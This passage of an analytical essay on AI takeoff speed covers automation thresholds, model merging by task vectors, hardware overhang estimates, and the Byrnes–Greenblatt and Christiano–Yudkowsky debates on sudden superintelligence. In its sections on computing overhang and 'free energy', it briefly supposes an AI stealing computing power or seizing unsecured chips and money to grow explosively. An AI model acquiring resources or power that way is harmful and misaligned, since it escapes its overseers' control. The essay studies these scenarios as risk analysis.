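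Another objection is that tasks have different thresholds for automation. AI Impacts points out that people vary in skill and that the gap between person and machine varies from task to task, so AI need not overtake people at every task at once. If a system improves steadily and the thresholds of 100 tasks are evenly spaced, the number of automatable tasks rises smoothly, though the change may be sudden for the people who do each task.

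That objection is weaker for jobs that need many skills at once. Suppose each job requires 20 skills, and a system's chance of having each skill is independent and equal to its coverage. At 67% coverage, the system can do only 0.03% of these jobs without help. At 83% it can do 2.6%, at 95% about 36%, and at 99% about 82%. If coverage rose steadily, hardly any jobs would be fully automated for years, and then a great many would be.

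People can often supply the missing skills. AI Impacts notes that cars will not suddenly become good at navigation when they start to drive themselves, because human drivers already use computers to find the way. Such cooperation lets firms benefit from each skill as it arrives, which spreads the gain over years. But it doesn't always work. For example, a car can't benefit from a computer's speed while a person is steering. Thresholds probably matter most in work of that kind, where keeping a person involved would cancel much of the benefit.

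### Common skills and rare ones

A fixed budget for every skill is also unrealistic, because developers will pay more for a skill that many customers want. Patel stresses how inefficiently models learn, but in *The data black hole at the center of AI* he also explains why companies can tolerate it. A person who had to read every public repository on GitHub to become a competent programmer would not be worth training, because they would be old by the time they finished and could then work on only one project at a time. A model can do all that reading and then use the skill in billions of sessions.

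Suppose a skill costs $10 million to add. If customers use it a billion times, the training adds one cent to the cost of each use. If they use it 10,000 times, it adds $1,000. If learning became a thousand times cheaper, the training cost per use would fall from one cent to a thousandth of a cent for the common skill, a saving too small for customers to notice. For the rare skill it would fall from $1,000 to $1, so a service that made no commercial sense might become a good business.

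If this is right, developers have already paid to train models in many of the most valuable common skills, or soon will, and cheaper learning would mainly help with rare and new tasks. An index built from tests of common skills might show only part of that improvement.

The improvement could still be large, because tasks that are individually rare can together form a very large class. Every hospital has its own forms and every factory has machines with their own quirks, and a developer can't spread the cost of teaching a model a skill over billions of sessions if only one firm needs it. Patel thinks even software engineers face problems every day that are unlike anything in a model's training. He would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026, when he was writing.

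Developers can't buy demonstrations of a completely new task, because nobody has done it yet. In the restaurant exchange, Byrnes complained to the reader that "sample efficiency" is often a misleading term, because people often do things that have never been done before, so the number of samples is zero. The reader answered that one can still give a person and an AI the same material and compare how much each learns. That comparison also makes sense for new tasks if the material includes the learner's own failed attempts. For example, three failed reactions give a chemist evidence about the fourth.

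### Copies that share what they learn

More efficient learning could have a much larger effect if many copies of a system pooled what they learned. In the 2025 interview, Sutskever compared superintelligence to a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little and is eager to become a programmer or a doctor, rather than to a finished mind that knows every job. He agreed when Patel summed this up as a mind that can learn to do every job.

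Patel then raised the idea that copies of one model could work throughout the economy, each learning a different job, and pool what they learned. The result would be one model that could do every job. He argued that this model would in effect be superintelligent, even if no AI had done any research to improve its own software. He also argued that people can't merge their minds in the same way.

Patel thinks new employees at Sutskever's company probably become productive within six months. If every job took six months to learn, one person would need 500 years to learn 1,000 jobs, while 1,000 copies of an AI could learn one each in six months. The copies would still need 500 years of experience in total, so pooling what they learn saves time but doesn't reduce the amount of learning required.

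Sutskever neither accepted nor rejected the conclusion about superintelligence. He said that wide deployment would probably bring rapid economic growth, but that the rate was hard to predict because the world is very big and different parts of it move at different speeds. He also predicted that AI companies would specialise. One might use a great deal of computing and experience to become excellent at litigation, for example, and its competitors would not want to repeat that learning. Patel objected that the first company with such a learner could assign a copy to every job. Sutskever called this a valid argument but kept his "strong intuition" that things would turn out differently. He expected diminishing returns from copies of a single researcher, because research benefits from people who think differently.

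The pooling idea depends partly on finding a way to combine what separate copies have learned. Researchers can already do a simple version of this. They train several copies of a model on different tasks, then subtract the original parameters from each copy's new ones. The result is each copy's "task vector", a record of everything training changed. They then multiply each task vector by a chosen weight and add the results to the original parameters.

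The changes can conflict. Suppose training one copy on law raises a parameter by 0.4 and training another on cookery lowers it by 0.4. The changes cancel, so the merged model loses what both copies learned in that parameter. *MeMo* (2026), a study of models that serve as memories, describes a method called TIES that drops the smallest changes and settles the rest by a vote on direction, weighted by size. If law raised the parameter by 0.4 and cookery lowered it by only 0.3, TIES would keep the change for law and discard the one for cookery.

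*Learning Not To Interfere* (2026) measured the damage by taking a model trained for one task and gradually adding the task vectors of models trained for others. These additions could substantially impair the model's performance on its own task. Training one model on all the tasks together avoids some of this, because the model can share knowledge across tasks as it learns. *Model Merging* (2026) explains that copies trained separately lack this coordination, so their changes may overlap destructively. A model trained on the tasks in sequence, however, tends to forget the earlier ones.

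According to *Unified Prediction and Planning via Conflict-Aware Disjoint Parameter Training* (2026), simple merging often works reasonably well in very large models, which have room to store different skills in different parameters. Earlier researchers had found that keeping the largest 10% of the parameter changes, or even 1%, could be enough to preserve a skill in such models. But in the study's compact model, the changes overlapped and other merging methods performed poorly.

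Copies of one commercial model might conflict more when merged than these results for large models suggest. In earlier work on merging AI agents, training had changed relatively few parameters in each agent, and different ones in different agents. But those agents came from separate groups that used different algorithms and data. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied agents trained with a single recipe and found that training had changed many parameters, and the same ones in each agent. It attributes this to LoRA, a training method that uses less computing power by forcing changes into a compact form, and not to what the agents had learned. A company that let thousands of copies learn at work would probably use one recipe for all of them too.

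A merged agent also has to keep its habits throughout a long task. *BACAM* (2026) notes that existing methods don't directly assess whether an agent keeps its behaviour over many exchanges. An agent might answer every question about bookkeeping correctly but lose the habit of checking the totals before closing the accounts.

A company could avoid much of the problem by keeping the copies as 1,000 separate specialists instead of merging them, and sending each task to the right one, as a hospital does with patients. This would work less well on problems that need several kinds of knowledge in one copy, but specialists can consult each other.

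Copies could also teach each other through examples. Developers already transfer skills between models this way. Patel says they can easily extract training data from a competitor's public service, and he thinks this is why open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Today the receiving model needs a great many examples, but a system that learned as efficiently as a person would need far fewer. A copy that had spent six months running a restaurant could then write a manual that the other copies could read in an afternoon.

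## Unused resources that a breakthrough could draw on

Thousands of copies that learn and teach each other need thousands of chips. If factories had to make those chips after the breakthrough, capability would grow only as fast as they could produce them. Capability could grow much faster if people could switch existing chips to the new method. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines this situation. A new method might also draw on recorded human knowledge, abilities in which AI models already exceed people, and published research about the brain.

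### Why a late insight could make a larger jump

The hardware argument goes back at least to Shulman and Sandberg's *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), which responded to forecasters who expected cheap processors to bring human-level AI within a few decades. Sandberg's summary of their talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), points out that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical improvement in machine intelligence. Progress in AI may have depended on rare inventions that extra researchers can't do much to speed up. Sandberg thought that 10,000 people working for one year probably couldn't achieve more than 1,000 people working for ten.

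If hardware is the limit, developers will build the first human-level AI as soon as they can afford enough computing. That one system will use nearly all of it, and further growth will have to wait for new chips. If ideas are the limit, hardware will keep improving long after it is sufficient for human-level AI. When the right idea comes, its discoverers can immediately run many copies of the system, or faster and larger versions. Sandberg concluded that an early arrival would be fairly gentle and a late one very sharp, and that it is hard to argue coherently for a late but smooth one. *Future technology merger or trainwreck* (2011) quotes a similar warning from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, that every year without the algorithm adds to this surplus of hardware, known as the hardware overhang.

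Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Suppose the total stock of AI computing power grows at that rate, and today's stock could run exactly one copy of some future system. If the breakthrough came in five years, the stock could run 98 copies, and if it came in ten, about 9,500.

After the ten-year wait, the new method would gain ten years of hardware growth in one step, just enough to count as a moderate discontinuity by AI Impacts' measure. But language models would already have been running on the same chips, so a broad index of AI capability would already include much of what the extra hardware can do. The new method would therefore have to beat a higher trend to produce a discontinuity in that index.

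Some insights replace computing power, so they lose value as chips get cheaper. For example, a chess program that can search very deeply has less need of hand-written advice about openings. Other insights make additional computing power more productive, so they are worth more if they come late, when more of it is available. The scale-dependent methods that Gundlach and colleagues identified suggest that this second type has been important in AI.

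### How many training runs the computing would buy

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that his undiscovered algorithm would need a thousandth of the computing that went into GPT-4, OpenAI's leading language model of 2023. He puts GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10^25 operations (single steps of arithmetic), so the new system would take 2 × 10^22. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10^26, the most of any training run it knows of. The same computing would pay for 25,000 of Byrnes's runs:

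5 × 10^26 ÷ 2 × 10^22 = 25,000

A commenter under Byrnes's post gives a less optimistic figure, estimating that a human brain performs perhaps 3 × 10^23 operations in a lifetime. That much computing would have cost about $200,000 in 2025. Grok 4's budget would cover about 1,700 such lifetimes.

Microsoft's data centre in Atlanta could repeat GPT-4's training 23 times a month, according to Jaeho Lee (2025) in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*. Newer estimates for models are more speculative. Nesov (2026), in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, puts a leading 2026 model, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5, at 1.3 × 10^27 operations and expects 2 × 10^28 for a model in 2028.

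| Computing available | Operations | Runs at Byrnes's figure | Runs at one human lifetime each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training of Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 25,000 | 1,700 |
| One month at the largest data centre of December 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 23,000 | 1,500 |
| Training of a leading 2026 model | 1.3 × 10^27 | 65,000 | 4,300 |
| Training of a leading 2028 model | 2 × 10^28 | 1,000,000 | 67,000 |

All these inputs are uncertain. Developers rarely publish how much computing they use, so outsiders estimate it from remarks about cost or the size of a data centre. For example, Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* gives 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the estimate ranges from 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26, a factor of nine.

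It is far more uncertain how much compute an undiscovered algorithm would need. Byrnes says his guess rests largely on his opinions about what the brain computes, and he doesn't defend it in the post. Spread over 18 years of life, his figure implies that the brain does about 3.5 × 10^13 operations a second, and the commenter's implies about 5 × 10^14. Both figures could be much too low if training also had to repeat some of evolution's work. The commenter gives that possibility some weight, but less than the lifetime figure, because evolution seems extremely wasteful. If the new method needed 5 × 10^26 operations, Grok 4's training compute would be enough for only one run.

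Another commenter objects to counting operations at all, because present chips are much better at arithmetic than at storing and moving the amount of information in the brain's connections. Suppose each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses needs one byte. An H100, a common Nvidia AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so storing one brain's connections would take 1,250 of them.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were in operation. Those could run 16 million copies of an AI if each copy needed one chip, which is roughly what Byrnes expects, but only 12,800 if each needed 1,250 chips.

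A developer with enough computing power for 25,000 training runs could test thousands of variants of the method, or put it all into one much larger system. Either might turn a mediocre first version into a strong one within weeks. But more chips don't speed up learning that depends on events in the world, such as how a restaurant's customers react to a new menu.

### Chips that already have users

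These chips are already in use. Epoch AI describes supply as tight and says the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose about 30% in the first months of 2026. A new method would have to take chips from other uses, which is why the word "divert" matters in AI Impacts' definition.

Large developers could quickly move computing to a new method. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 1.25 to 2.2 million. Over that year, OpenAI divided its computing about equally between serving customers and research, including training. It could therefore have moved the equivalent of more than 800,000 H100s without reducing the computing it used to serve customers.

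A small group without a data centre could still afford the first few training runs, but running a huge number of copies of its system would be harder. At $2 an hour per chip, renting a million H100s would cost $48 million a day, so the group would need rich backers or a very profitable product, unless its system stole the computing power. The world's five best-equipped AI developers probably use less than half of all AI chips, so the group could rent from many other owners, but a sudden large order would push up the price.

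### An expensive first version

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who debated the post with Byrnes, expects the first useful version of any new method to need a very large cluster. If it used all the computing its developer could get, none would be left for copies or for anything bigger. An overhang would appear only as engineers reduced the computing the system needed.

Suppose one copy of the AI initially needs every available chip. Suppose also that the computing power a copy needs halves every seven months, about the rate of improvement Byrnes found in estimates for language models, and that the stock of chips grows by a factor of 2.5 each year. The chips could then run about 8 copies after one year, 67 after two and 550 after three. The number of copies grows very fast, but it doesn't leap in any single month.

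However, a system can need far more computing to train than to run. Nesov's 2026 model uses about 1.3 trillion parameters for each token, which takes roughly 2.6 × 10^12 operations. If its training lasted 100 days, the same chips could afterwards run over 4 million copies at 13 tokens a second, which one commenter on Nesov's post takes as the speed of human thought. Chips work less efficiently when producing text than when training, but even at a tenth of the efficiency they could run over 400,000 copies. Sandberg's conclusion that an early arrival leaves little computing to spare therefore holds only if the first system needs most of what is available to run, whereas today's language models need it mainly for training.

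### Recorded knowledge

A fast learner might absorb much of the world's recorded knowledge in days. But language models have already read a large part of it, and developers are starting to run short of text to train them on. Nesov projects that developers will want 4.5 times as much text as they have for a leading model in 2028, and 15 times as much in 2031.

The same text could still be an unused resource for a system that learns more from each page. The fivefold and tenfold data savings that Kim and colleagues and Q Labs achieved show that ordinary training fails to extract some useful information. Some of it is probably in facts that appear only once or twice, and some may be in combinations of facts that no reader has noticed. For example, one paper might report that a drug reduces a certain protein, while another, in a different field, reports that the protein makes a disease worse.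 A system that understood both could propose the drug as a treatment for the disease, even though neither paper mentions it.

A better learner would still need a clinical trial to find out whether a treatment works, and it couldn't use reading to learn things nobody has written down. Existing models already know most of what is in textbooks, so a better learner would add less to AI capabilities overall than it would if no machine had read anything before.

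### Abilities that models already have

Language models know more subjects than any person, can keep far more text in view at once, and work faster. If they lack just one ingredient, the first system to have it might have all these advantages too. Some writers call this a "cognitive capability overhang".

In the first scenario, developers already have every important idea. As they train larger models, the models go from doing an intern's work to doing a leading researcher's. This progress might take only months, but it is continuous. In the second scenario, an essential idea is missing. Models become superhuman at one task after another but can't carry out open-ended science until someone adds that idea. The new system might be a crude early example of its kind, as GPT-2 was among language models, and still be the most capable mind on Earth, because it starts with everything its predecessors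 could do. Going from useful tools to superintelligence could then take hours or days.

Suppose research requires knowledge, speed and the ability to form new concepts, and is only as good as the weakest of the three. If a language model scores 95, 90 and 10 on these, its research scores 10. A breakthrough that raised the last score to 60 would immediately raise research to 60, because the other two abilities are already above that level. If the last score instead rose by 5 points a year, research would also improve by 5 points a year. The existing abilities would prevent other delays, but research would jump only if the ability to form new concepts did.

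All this assumes that the new ingredient can be added to a language model. Byrnes expects his algorithm to start from random settings, and a system trained that way would start with none of a language model's knowledge. Nobody could simply copy that knowledge into a differently built system, because each parameter in a language model has meaning only in combination with the others in the same network.

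Some of Byrnes's readers doubt that the learner would be so different. One, who has built models of the basal ganglia, deep in the brain, thinks the cortex does roughly what a language model does, perhaps more efficiently. The reader thinks language models mainly lack counterparts to the regions beneath the cortex, so AGI will probably be a language model with some extra parts. Such a system would keep the language model's knowledge. When another reader raised a similar possibility, Byrnes replied that the cortex is the crucial part, and that the brain's other components are either irrelevant to language models or already familiar to their developers.

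Even a learner that started from nothing could get knowledge from a language model by asking it questions. This would be slower than inheriting the knowledge but much faster than rediscovering it. The learner could also leave the facts in the model and look them up when needed, but then it would have to know what to ask. A chemist who remembers a thousand reactions may notice that a new one resembles an old one, while someone relying on a reference book might never think to look up the old one.

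Adding all the overhangs together is therefore a mistake. A learner that needs little computing and starts from scratch would leave plenty of computing spare, but it would have to acquire its knowledge first. An ingredient added to a language model would have the model's knowledge immediately, but the combined system would probably need at least as much computing to run as the model alone. Developers could also try the ingredient on small models and improve it step by step. The most dramatic scenario requires a system that both needs little computing and starts with a language model's knowledge.

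### Published neuroscience

Byrnes also describes a "neuroscience overhang" of about 100,000 published papers on how the brain works in detail. He claims that once researchers understand in broad outline how the brain figures things out, they will be able to look up its smaller tricks whenever they get stuck. The literature would shorten the time between a first version of an AI and a good one, but unlike spare chips, it wouldn't make a finished AI more capable.

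At an hour per paper, one person would need 50 working years to read this literature. Language models could already search it much faster, so reading time is probably not the main obstacle. Knowing which findings matter is harder. A paper may describe a connection between two types of neuron in great detail without explaining what the connection is for, and it is unclear whether an outline of the brain's algorithm would make that obvious. Greenblatt thinks it is possible but unlikely that the literature would lead to rapid progress, especially before AI can automate AI research. The papers would help much less if the breakthrough were a method unlike the brain's, such as program search.

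### Whether others would use the resources first

People who expect gradual progress reply that valuable resources don't stay unused for long. If spare chips can make up for an inefficient algorithm, somebody will use them to get an inefficient version working long before an efficient one exists. Each improved version will then use a little more of what is available, so little will be left for the last one.

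Byrnes calls these resources "free energy", a term he takes from Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of superintelligence. It means unused opportunities for an AI to gain power or influence, such as untapped ways to make money and chips that nobody has hacked, secured or bid up in price. Christiano has suggested that well-behaved AI systems could use up this free energy first, leaving less for a dangerous AI that might otherwise grow explosively.

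Byrnes answers that the amount of free energy depends on the competence of whoever is looking for it. A superintelligence may find a great deal where a person or a mediocre AI would find none. Even if mediocre AGIs worked all over the world for five years, he argues, they would leave untouched whatever was beyond their abilities. He adds that even if the rise came in three or five stages, at least one would still release enough free energy to overwhelm everything that came before.

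He is right that "unused" has no fixed meaning. The waste heaps of old gold mines were worthless until chemists found a way to extract the gold that earlier methods had left in them. But his answer also depends on how much AI improves at each step. Suppose there are 100 opportunities worth $1 billion each, one for every level of competence from 1 to 100. If the best AI rises from level 50 to level 100 by one level a month, each new system gains $1 billion. If it makes the same rise in a single jump, one new system gains $50 billion. The total is the same, but the overhang is dangerous only in the second case.

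The history of AI chips supports each side only in part. Sandberg and Tallinn expected spare hardware to accumulate through general progress in computing before anyone found the idea AI needed. Instead, the success of language models funded much of the hardware. Nvidia's AI sales rose more than fourfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Gradual progress has kept the chips in use, as its defenders would predict, but it has also led companies to build data centres that a better method could use.

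## Whether the first working version would be weak

How much a new method could gain from all those data centres depends on how good its first version is. In an online chat debate (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Christiano said this depends on whether people build the first version of a technology before or after the point at which having it becomes a very big deal. He thinks they build it somewhat before, so it starts out weak and matters more as they improve it. Byrnes expects almost no such gap. He thinks that by the time the undiscovered brain-like algorithm he has in mind does anything impressive, it will be close to superintelligence.

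### Thirty person-years or less

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that it would take 0 to 30 person-years of research and development to get from a brain-like system that seems irrelevant to one that figures things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field. A team of ten could do 30 person-years of work in three years. He contrasts his figure with AI 2027, a scenario in which the same progress takes millions of person-years.

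He expects the passage to take between zero and two years of calendar time. Zero would mean a single training run turned an obscure system into a superintelligence, perhaps within a week. He thinks a run from random settings to adult human level would take a couple of weeks on something like ten H100 chips, because machines can run faster than brains and gather experience in parallel. He assumes a speed-up of more than 100 times. At 100 times, an 18-year childhood would take a little over two months, so a two-week run would need a speed-up of nearly 500 times.

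Byrnes counts a system as "seeming irrelevant" until it helps with AI research, opens up huge commercial opportunities or is at least visibly intelligent. He accepts that getting a new method to this point will take a lot of work. Until then, he expects it to be about as prominent as probabilistic programming, a way of writing programs that reason about uncertainty. Probabilistic programming has some enthusiasts and a few niche uses, but most people ignore it. So Byrnes expects weak versions, but he doesn't expect them to matter to anyone outside a small field.

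Byrnes thinks little work remains after that point mainly because he believes intelligence has a simple core. He also thinks the new learner would get no head start from imitation. Language models become useful quickly because they learn to continue text that people have written, but imitation stops helping near the limit of what people already know. A brain-like learner wouldn't copy in the same way. When Byrnes doesn't understand something he hears, for example, he asks what it means instead of repeating it. Children who grow up without any grammatical language can also create one, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language, whereas a language model trained without any grammatical text would not start producing it.

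Such a learner has to reach human understanding by itself. Byrnes argues that anything that could stop it from becoming superintelligent would also stop it from mastering language and doing useful intellectual work. He compares it to AlphaZero, which took a lot of work to reach skilled human level and very little more to become far better than any human. Developers could then give it advantages over brains, such as more neurons, higher speed and copies that pool what they learn.

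As with spare chips, a defender of gradual progress can answer that developers would use size, speed and copying much earlier, leaving little to add at human level. Byrnes replies that this can't be true of every ingredient. He argues that slow progress would require a defect that lets the system do impressive things but keeps it short of superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of experiments, and he can't think of one.

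Byrnes's estimate is less extreme than it sounds, because its starting point rises as language models improve. A new method will attract attention only by doing things that language models can't do, so the better they get, the less it will have left to improve after that point. In an early 2026 interview with Liron, the host of *Doom Debates*, Byrnes said that he had never had a strong opinion on how far language models would get, but that he would probably have been surprised by how powerful they had become. He no longer says that they will "plateau", since they may keep getting better in some respects, as chess programs do. He still thinks that in other respects they will never match the human brain. If he is right, the later the new method arrives, the higher the level it will start from, and the smaller the jump in the best available AI will be.

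### Weak versions that people would use

In his reply under the post, Greenblatt expects people to have an incomplete version of any powerful method before the complete one. They might combine this early version with language models, and its gains would then appear as part of the existing trend or bend it somewhat. He thinks that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card, someone with a much bigger cluster will train a system that automates large parts of AI research.

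He also doubts that a simple core means quick development. He thinks a 30-page guide could explain the simple core of much of a modern language model, but researchers still needed many years to get from that core to today's models. The brain also looks far more complicated to him than a language model.

Greenblatt and Byrnes disagree about whether adding imitation would help. Greenblatt thinks developers could add it to almost any method. He acknowledges that brains imitate much less than language models do, but thinks a modified brain-like algorithm would probably perform better after using 10^26 operations to learn to imitate the best data, and that it would become useful earlier in its development. Byrnes imagines a module in Alice's brain that makes her say whatever she has heard Bob say in the same situation, and he expects it to hinder her understanding. He grants that predicting what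 Bob would say helps her, but says she can do that without saying it herself. If developers did add imitation, he would expect a result no better than a language model, and his claim is only about what comes after that.

Greenblatt answered that it doesn't matter whether one calls this imitation or prediction, as long as data from people make progress through the human range more continuous. Another participant added that even a learner that never imitates might slow down near human level, because people learn a great deal from other people, and a machine that does the same will run out of people to learn from.

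Byrnes compared language models to older programs for the board game Go, which played quite well, and the new method to AlphaGo and its successors, which beat everyone. Greenblatt pointed out that this comparison implies language models would first automate a substantial share of human work, and the new method would then overtake the best people over a year or two, using vast amounts of computing. Byrnes had called the comparison imperfect, but it fits Greenblatt's forecast better than Byrnes's own.

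### What would slow it down

Greenblatt answers Byrnes's challenge by arguing that an early version might be inefficient. It might need 1,000 times the computing of a human lifetime to match top experts, while already beating people at various specific tasks. If a lifetime takes 3 × 10^23 operations, that comes to 3 × 10^26, somewhat less than Grok 4's training used. A large developer could afford one such run today, but not the thousands it would need to explore many variants. If the computing required then halved every seven months, as it has for language models, the method would take ten halvings, or nearly six years, to become as efficient as the brain.

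This meets the challenge, because a system can be impressive for years and still be too expensive to improve quickly. But it assumes that the early version is very wasteful and becomes more efficient at about the old rate.

Greenblatt also tried to measure how long AI takes to pass through the human range. He used standard deviations to express how far a player is from the middle of the field. Among 100,000 to a million Go players, the best is about 4.5 standard deviations above the median. Greenblatt counts a player as skilled at 2 and a program as strongly superhuman at 7.5, which is 3 above the best human. The gap between skilled and strongly superhuman is therefore 5.5 standard deviations.

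Greenblatt's data come from AlphaGo Zero, a forerunner of AlphaZero that also learned by playing against itself. Between the 15th and the 40th hour of one training run, its rating rose from about that of the 1,000th-best human to somewhat above that of the best, a gain of perhaps 1.9 standard deviations for a bit less than three times the computing. That works out to around 4 standard deviations for ten times the computing. Greenblatt thinks this overstates the speed, because progress within a single run can look misleadingly fast and because the final version, which had a bigger network, seems to have used more computing to reach the same ratings. He therefore estimates 2 to 4 standard deviations per tenfold increase in computing, and says that going from skilled to strongly superhuman would take roughly 30 to 300 times as much computing.

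For AI in general, at the point where it matches top humans, Greenblatt expects a gain of only 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase in computing. To rise 5.5 standard deviations, computing has to grow by a factor of 10^(5.5 ÷ gain). He equates two years of overall AI progress with perhaps a 400-fold increase in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing, or a factor of 20 a year.

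| Gain per tenfold increase in computing | Increase needed for 5.5 standard deviations | Time at 20-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 standard deviations | 24 times | 1.1 years |
| 2 standard deviations | 560 times | 2.1 years |
| 1.2 standard deviations | 38,000 times | 3.5 years |

The last row is strong evidence for a gradual passage only if the first skilled system already uses most of the computing its developer can get. If that system needed only 2 × 10^22 operations, as Byrnes guesses, a developer with as much computing as trained Grok 4 could increase the amount 25,000-fold at once. Even at 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase, this would add about 5.3 standard deviations, nearly the whole distance. A low rate of return therefore doesn't rule out a jump if the method needs very little computing at first.

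Greenblatt is also unsure that the rate will stay low. He thinks a human brain ten times as large might gain about 4 standard deviations in IQ once it had adapted to its size. He can easily imagine AI gaining 4 to 6 standard deviations per tenfold increase when it becomes general, which would take it through the human range in months or maybe weeks.

Byrnes asked Greenblatt what the improvements in language-model algorithms since 2019 had been. Greenblatt replied that much of this was secret and suggested a paper on the DeepSeek V3 model. Byrnes later looked into the question for his essay on algorithmic progress and decided that the usual story, in which a long series of improvements adds up over many years, is somewhat misleading. To the extent it is true, he thinks the cause is language models' reliance on data and computing, which a brain-like learner wouldn't share. He added a note to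 the post in July 2026 explaining why he stands by his original claim.

Neither Greenblatt nor Byrnes can settle this with evidence from language models alone. Greenblatt extrapolates from language models to another paradigm, while Byrnes argues that an algorithm nobody has seen would be an exception.

### One large insight or one small part

Greenblatt's reply builds on an argument from Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018). Christiano reasoned that it is easier to work out how to make a slightly worse version of something, so somebody will build a slightly worse AGI before anybody builds full AGI. The slightly worse system would already have transformed the world by the time the full version arrived.

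Yudkowsky accepts that forerunners usually exist, but he denies that they have nearly the same effects. An hour before the first nuclear reactor went critical in Chicago, its pile of material was almost critical. The Wright brothers built prototypes, but none that flew 80% slower. And no cryptocurrency launched a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. So an AI system with 19 of its successor's 20 insights may still have far less than 95% of its successor's abilities.

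Christiano doesn't see why AI would have a "secret sauce", an insight without which nobody can reach general intelligence however hard they try. He thinks such cases have been uncommon in the history of technology, and that past applications of AI have depended relatively little on key insights. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs that could have happened many years earlier are rare in technologies with extreme profit potential. His examples of such breakthroughs include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, a new shape of baseball bat and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. They show that people can overlook a good idea for a long time, but nobody was spending billions of dollars a year to find any of them.

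The last part could be a small insight, though. The wiki entry *Missing gear for intelligence* distinguishes a secret sauce from a "missing gear", a small final piece that still makes capabilities jump. A huge conceptual breakthrough may need an exceptional group, but a small project could stumble on a missing gear a week before its competitors. The entry quotes Wei Dai, who argues that John von Neumann's brain must have been built very much like a typical professor's. If so, a few design tweaks might produce a similar gain in AI.

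How much the last part of a system matters depends on how the parts work together. Suppose a system has 20 parts. If each part adds the same amount to performance, 19 parts give 95% of the total. If each part doubles performance, 19 parts give 50%. If the system works only when every part is present, 19 parts give nothing. In the doubling case, adding one part a month would raise performance about a thousandfold in ten months, but no single part would produce a leap.

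A commenter on Byrnes's post argued that the brain can't be an all-or-nothing case, because evolution proceeds by small changes that each have to be useful when they appear. The brain must therefore be made of many innovations that help individually. Researchers who had found only some of them might have an AGI that was incredibly expensive to run, or one about as capable as an unskilled person, and might then spend a long time looking for the rest. The commenter granted that one innovation could still provide most of the value. In a related passage quoted in the wiki entry, Yudkowsky says that an evolutionary path can't contain a missing gear in the literal sense.

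But engineers don't have to add the parts in the order that evolution did. Another participant gave the example of the steam engine, which inventors developed through a series of simpler working machines. Someone who copied a modern engine piece by piece, however, might have nothing that ran until they added the last piece. Researchers who copied the brain could be in the same position. A part that helped an early mammal survive may also do nothing that an AI developer would pay for. A missing gear therefore seems more plausible if researchers reverse-engineer the brain than if they build up their own method and keep only the changes that improve its results.

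Christiano also expects heavy investment to make progress more gradual. A technology is easier to improve when little has been spent on it, and he thinks AlphaGo's successors benefited from a shift from single programmers to a large team at the AI company DeepMind. He expects the industry to have invested trillions of dollars by the time AGI is close, leaving fewer easy gains. This is a good argument about language models, but it also implies that a neglected method should improve quickly once a rich developer takes it up, which is close to what Byrnes predicts.

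In the 2021 debate, Christiano suggested estimating the speed of takeoff by how long AI takes to double its usefulness in a field once it has gradually become as useful as people. He put this at around a year, not weeks. He also predicted that bad coding assistants, followed by slightly less bad ones, would make programming much faster before anything more dramatic happened. Codex, OpenAI's coding model, had just come out. Christiano thought it was not yet useful, while Yudkowsky thought it had suddenly appeared at a surprisingly high level.

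By early 2026, Liron, who had been programming since the age of ten, rarely looked at code any more because giving an AI agent spoken instructions was quicker. Christiano's prediction about coding assistants has therefore held up well. But these assistants all belong to one paradigm, so we can't tell from their record how quickly a different one would improve.

### From apes to people

Yudkowsky's most important example of a small change with an enormous effect, which Byrnes also uses, is the short evolutionary distance between chimpanzees and people. Yudkowsky thinks chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain technology that people have, yet no chimpanzee has built a spaceship that gets even a tenth of the way to the Moon. Natural selection works by adding a small number of genes, so a modest addition to an ape's brain must be able to open up a huge number of fields at once.

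Christiano replies that chimpanzees are bad at science because evolution never selected for it. Selection steadily changes the traits it selects for, but other traits may change abruptly. Developers will select AI systems for usefulness, so he expects usefulness to rise steadily.

A student who has worked on physics for years may learn abstract algebra very fast once they need it. Someone who tested only their algebra would see a sudden jump, although the student had been learning steadily. On Christiano's account, human achievements in science are like the student's algebra.

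Yudkowsky answers that this explains why evolution took so long, but that the result still shows a small change to a brain can produce very wide abilities, whatever evolution was selecting for. He thinks it very plausible that AI will first become general at a below-human level, as Christiano expects, but sees no reason why it should then stay there for years.

Culture may also explain the leap. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill reaches an average of ten people, counting the first, before someone gets it wrong. At 95% it reaches 20 people, and at 99% it reaches 100. Beyond some level of accuracy, a group can add new skills faster than it loses old ones, and its knowledge builds up over generations. A small improvement in memory or attention could therefore have very large effects without a sudden change in intelligence. People had essentially modern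 brains for tens of thousands of years before they began to farm.

Language models have absorbed much of what people have written down, so they have many of the benefits of culture without having learned to build one. They are much worse at adding to culture than at absorbing it, because most of them lack continual learning. If culture explains most of our ancestors' leap, a model that kept what it learned and passed it on accurately to other copies might cross a similar threshold.

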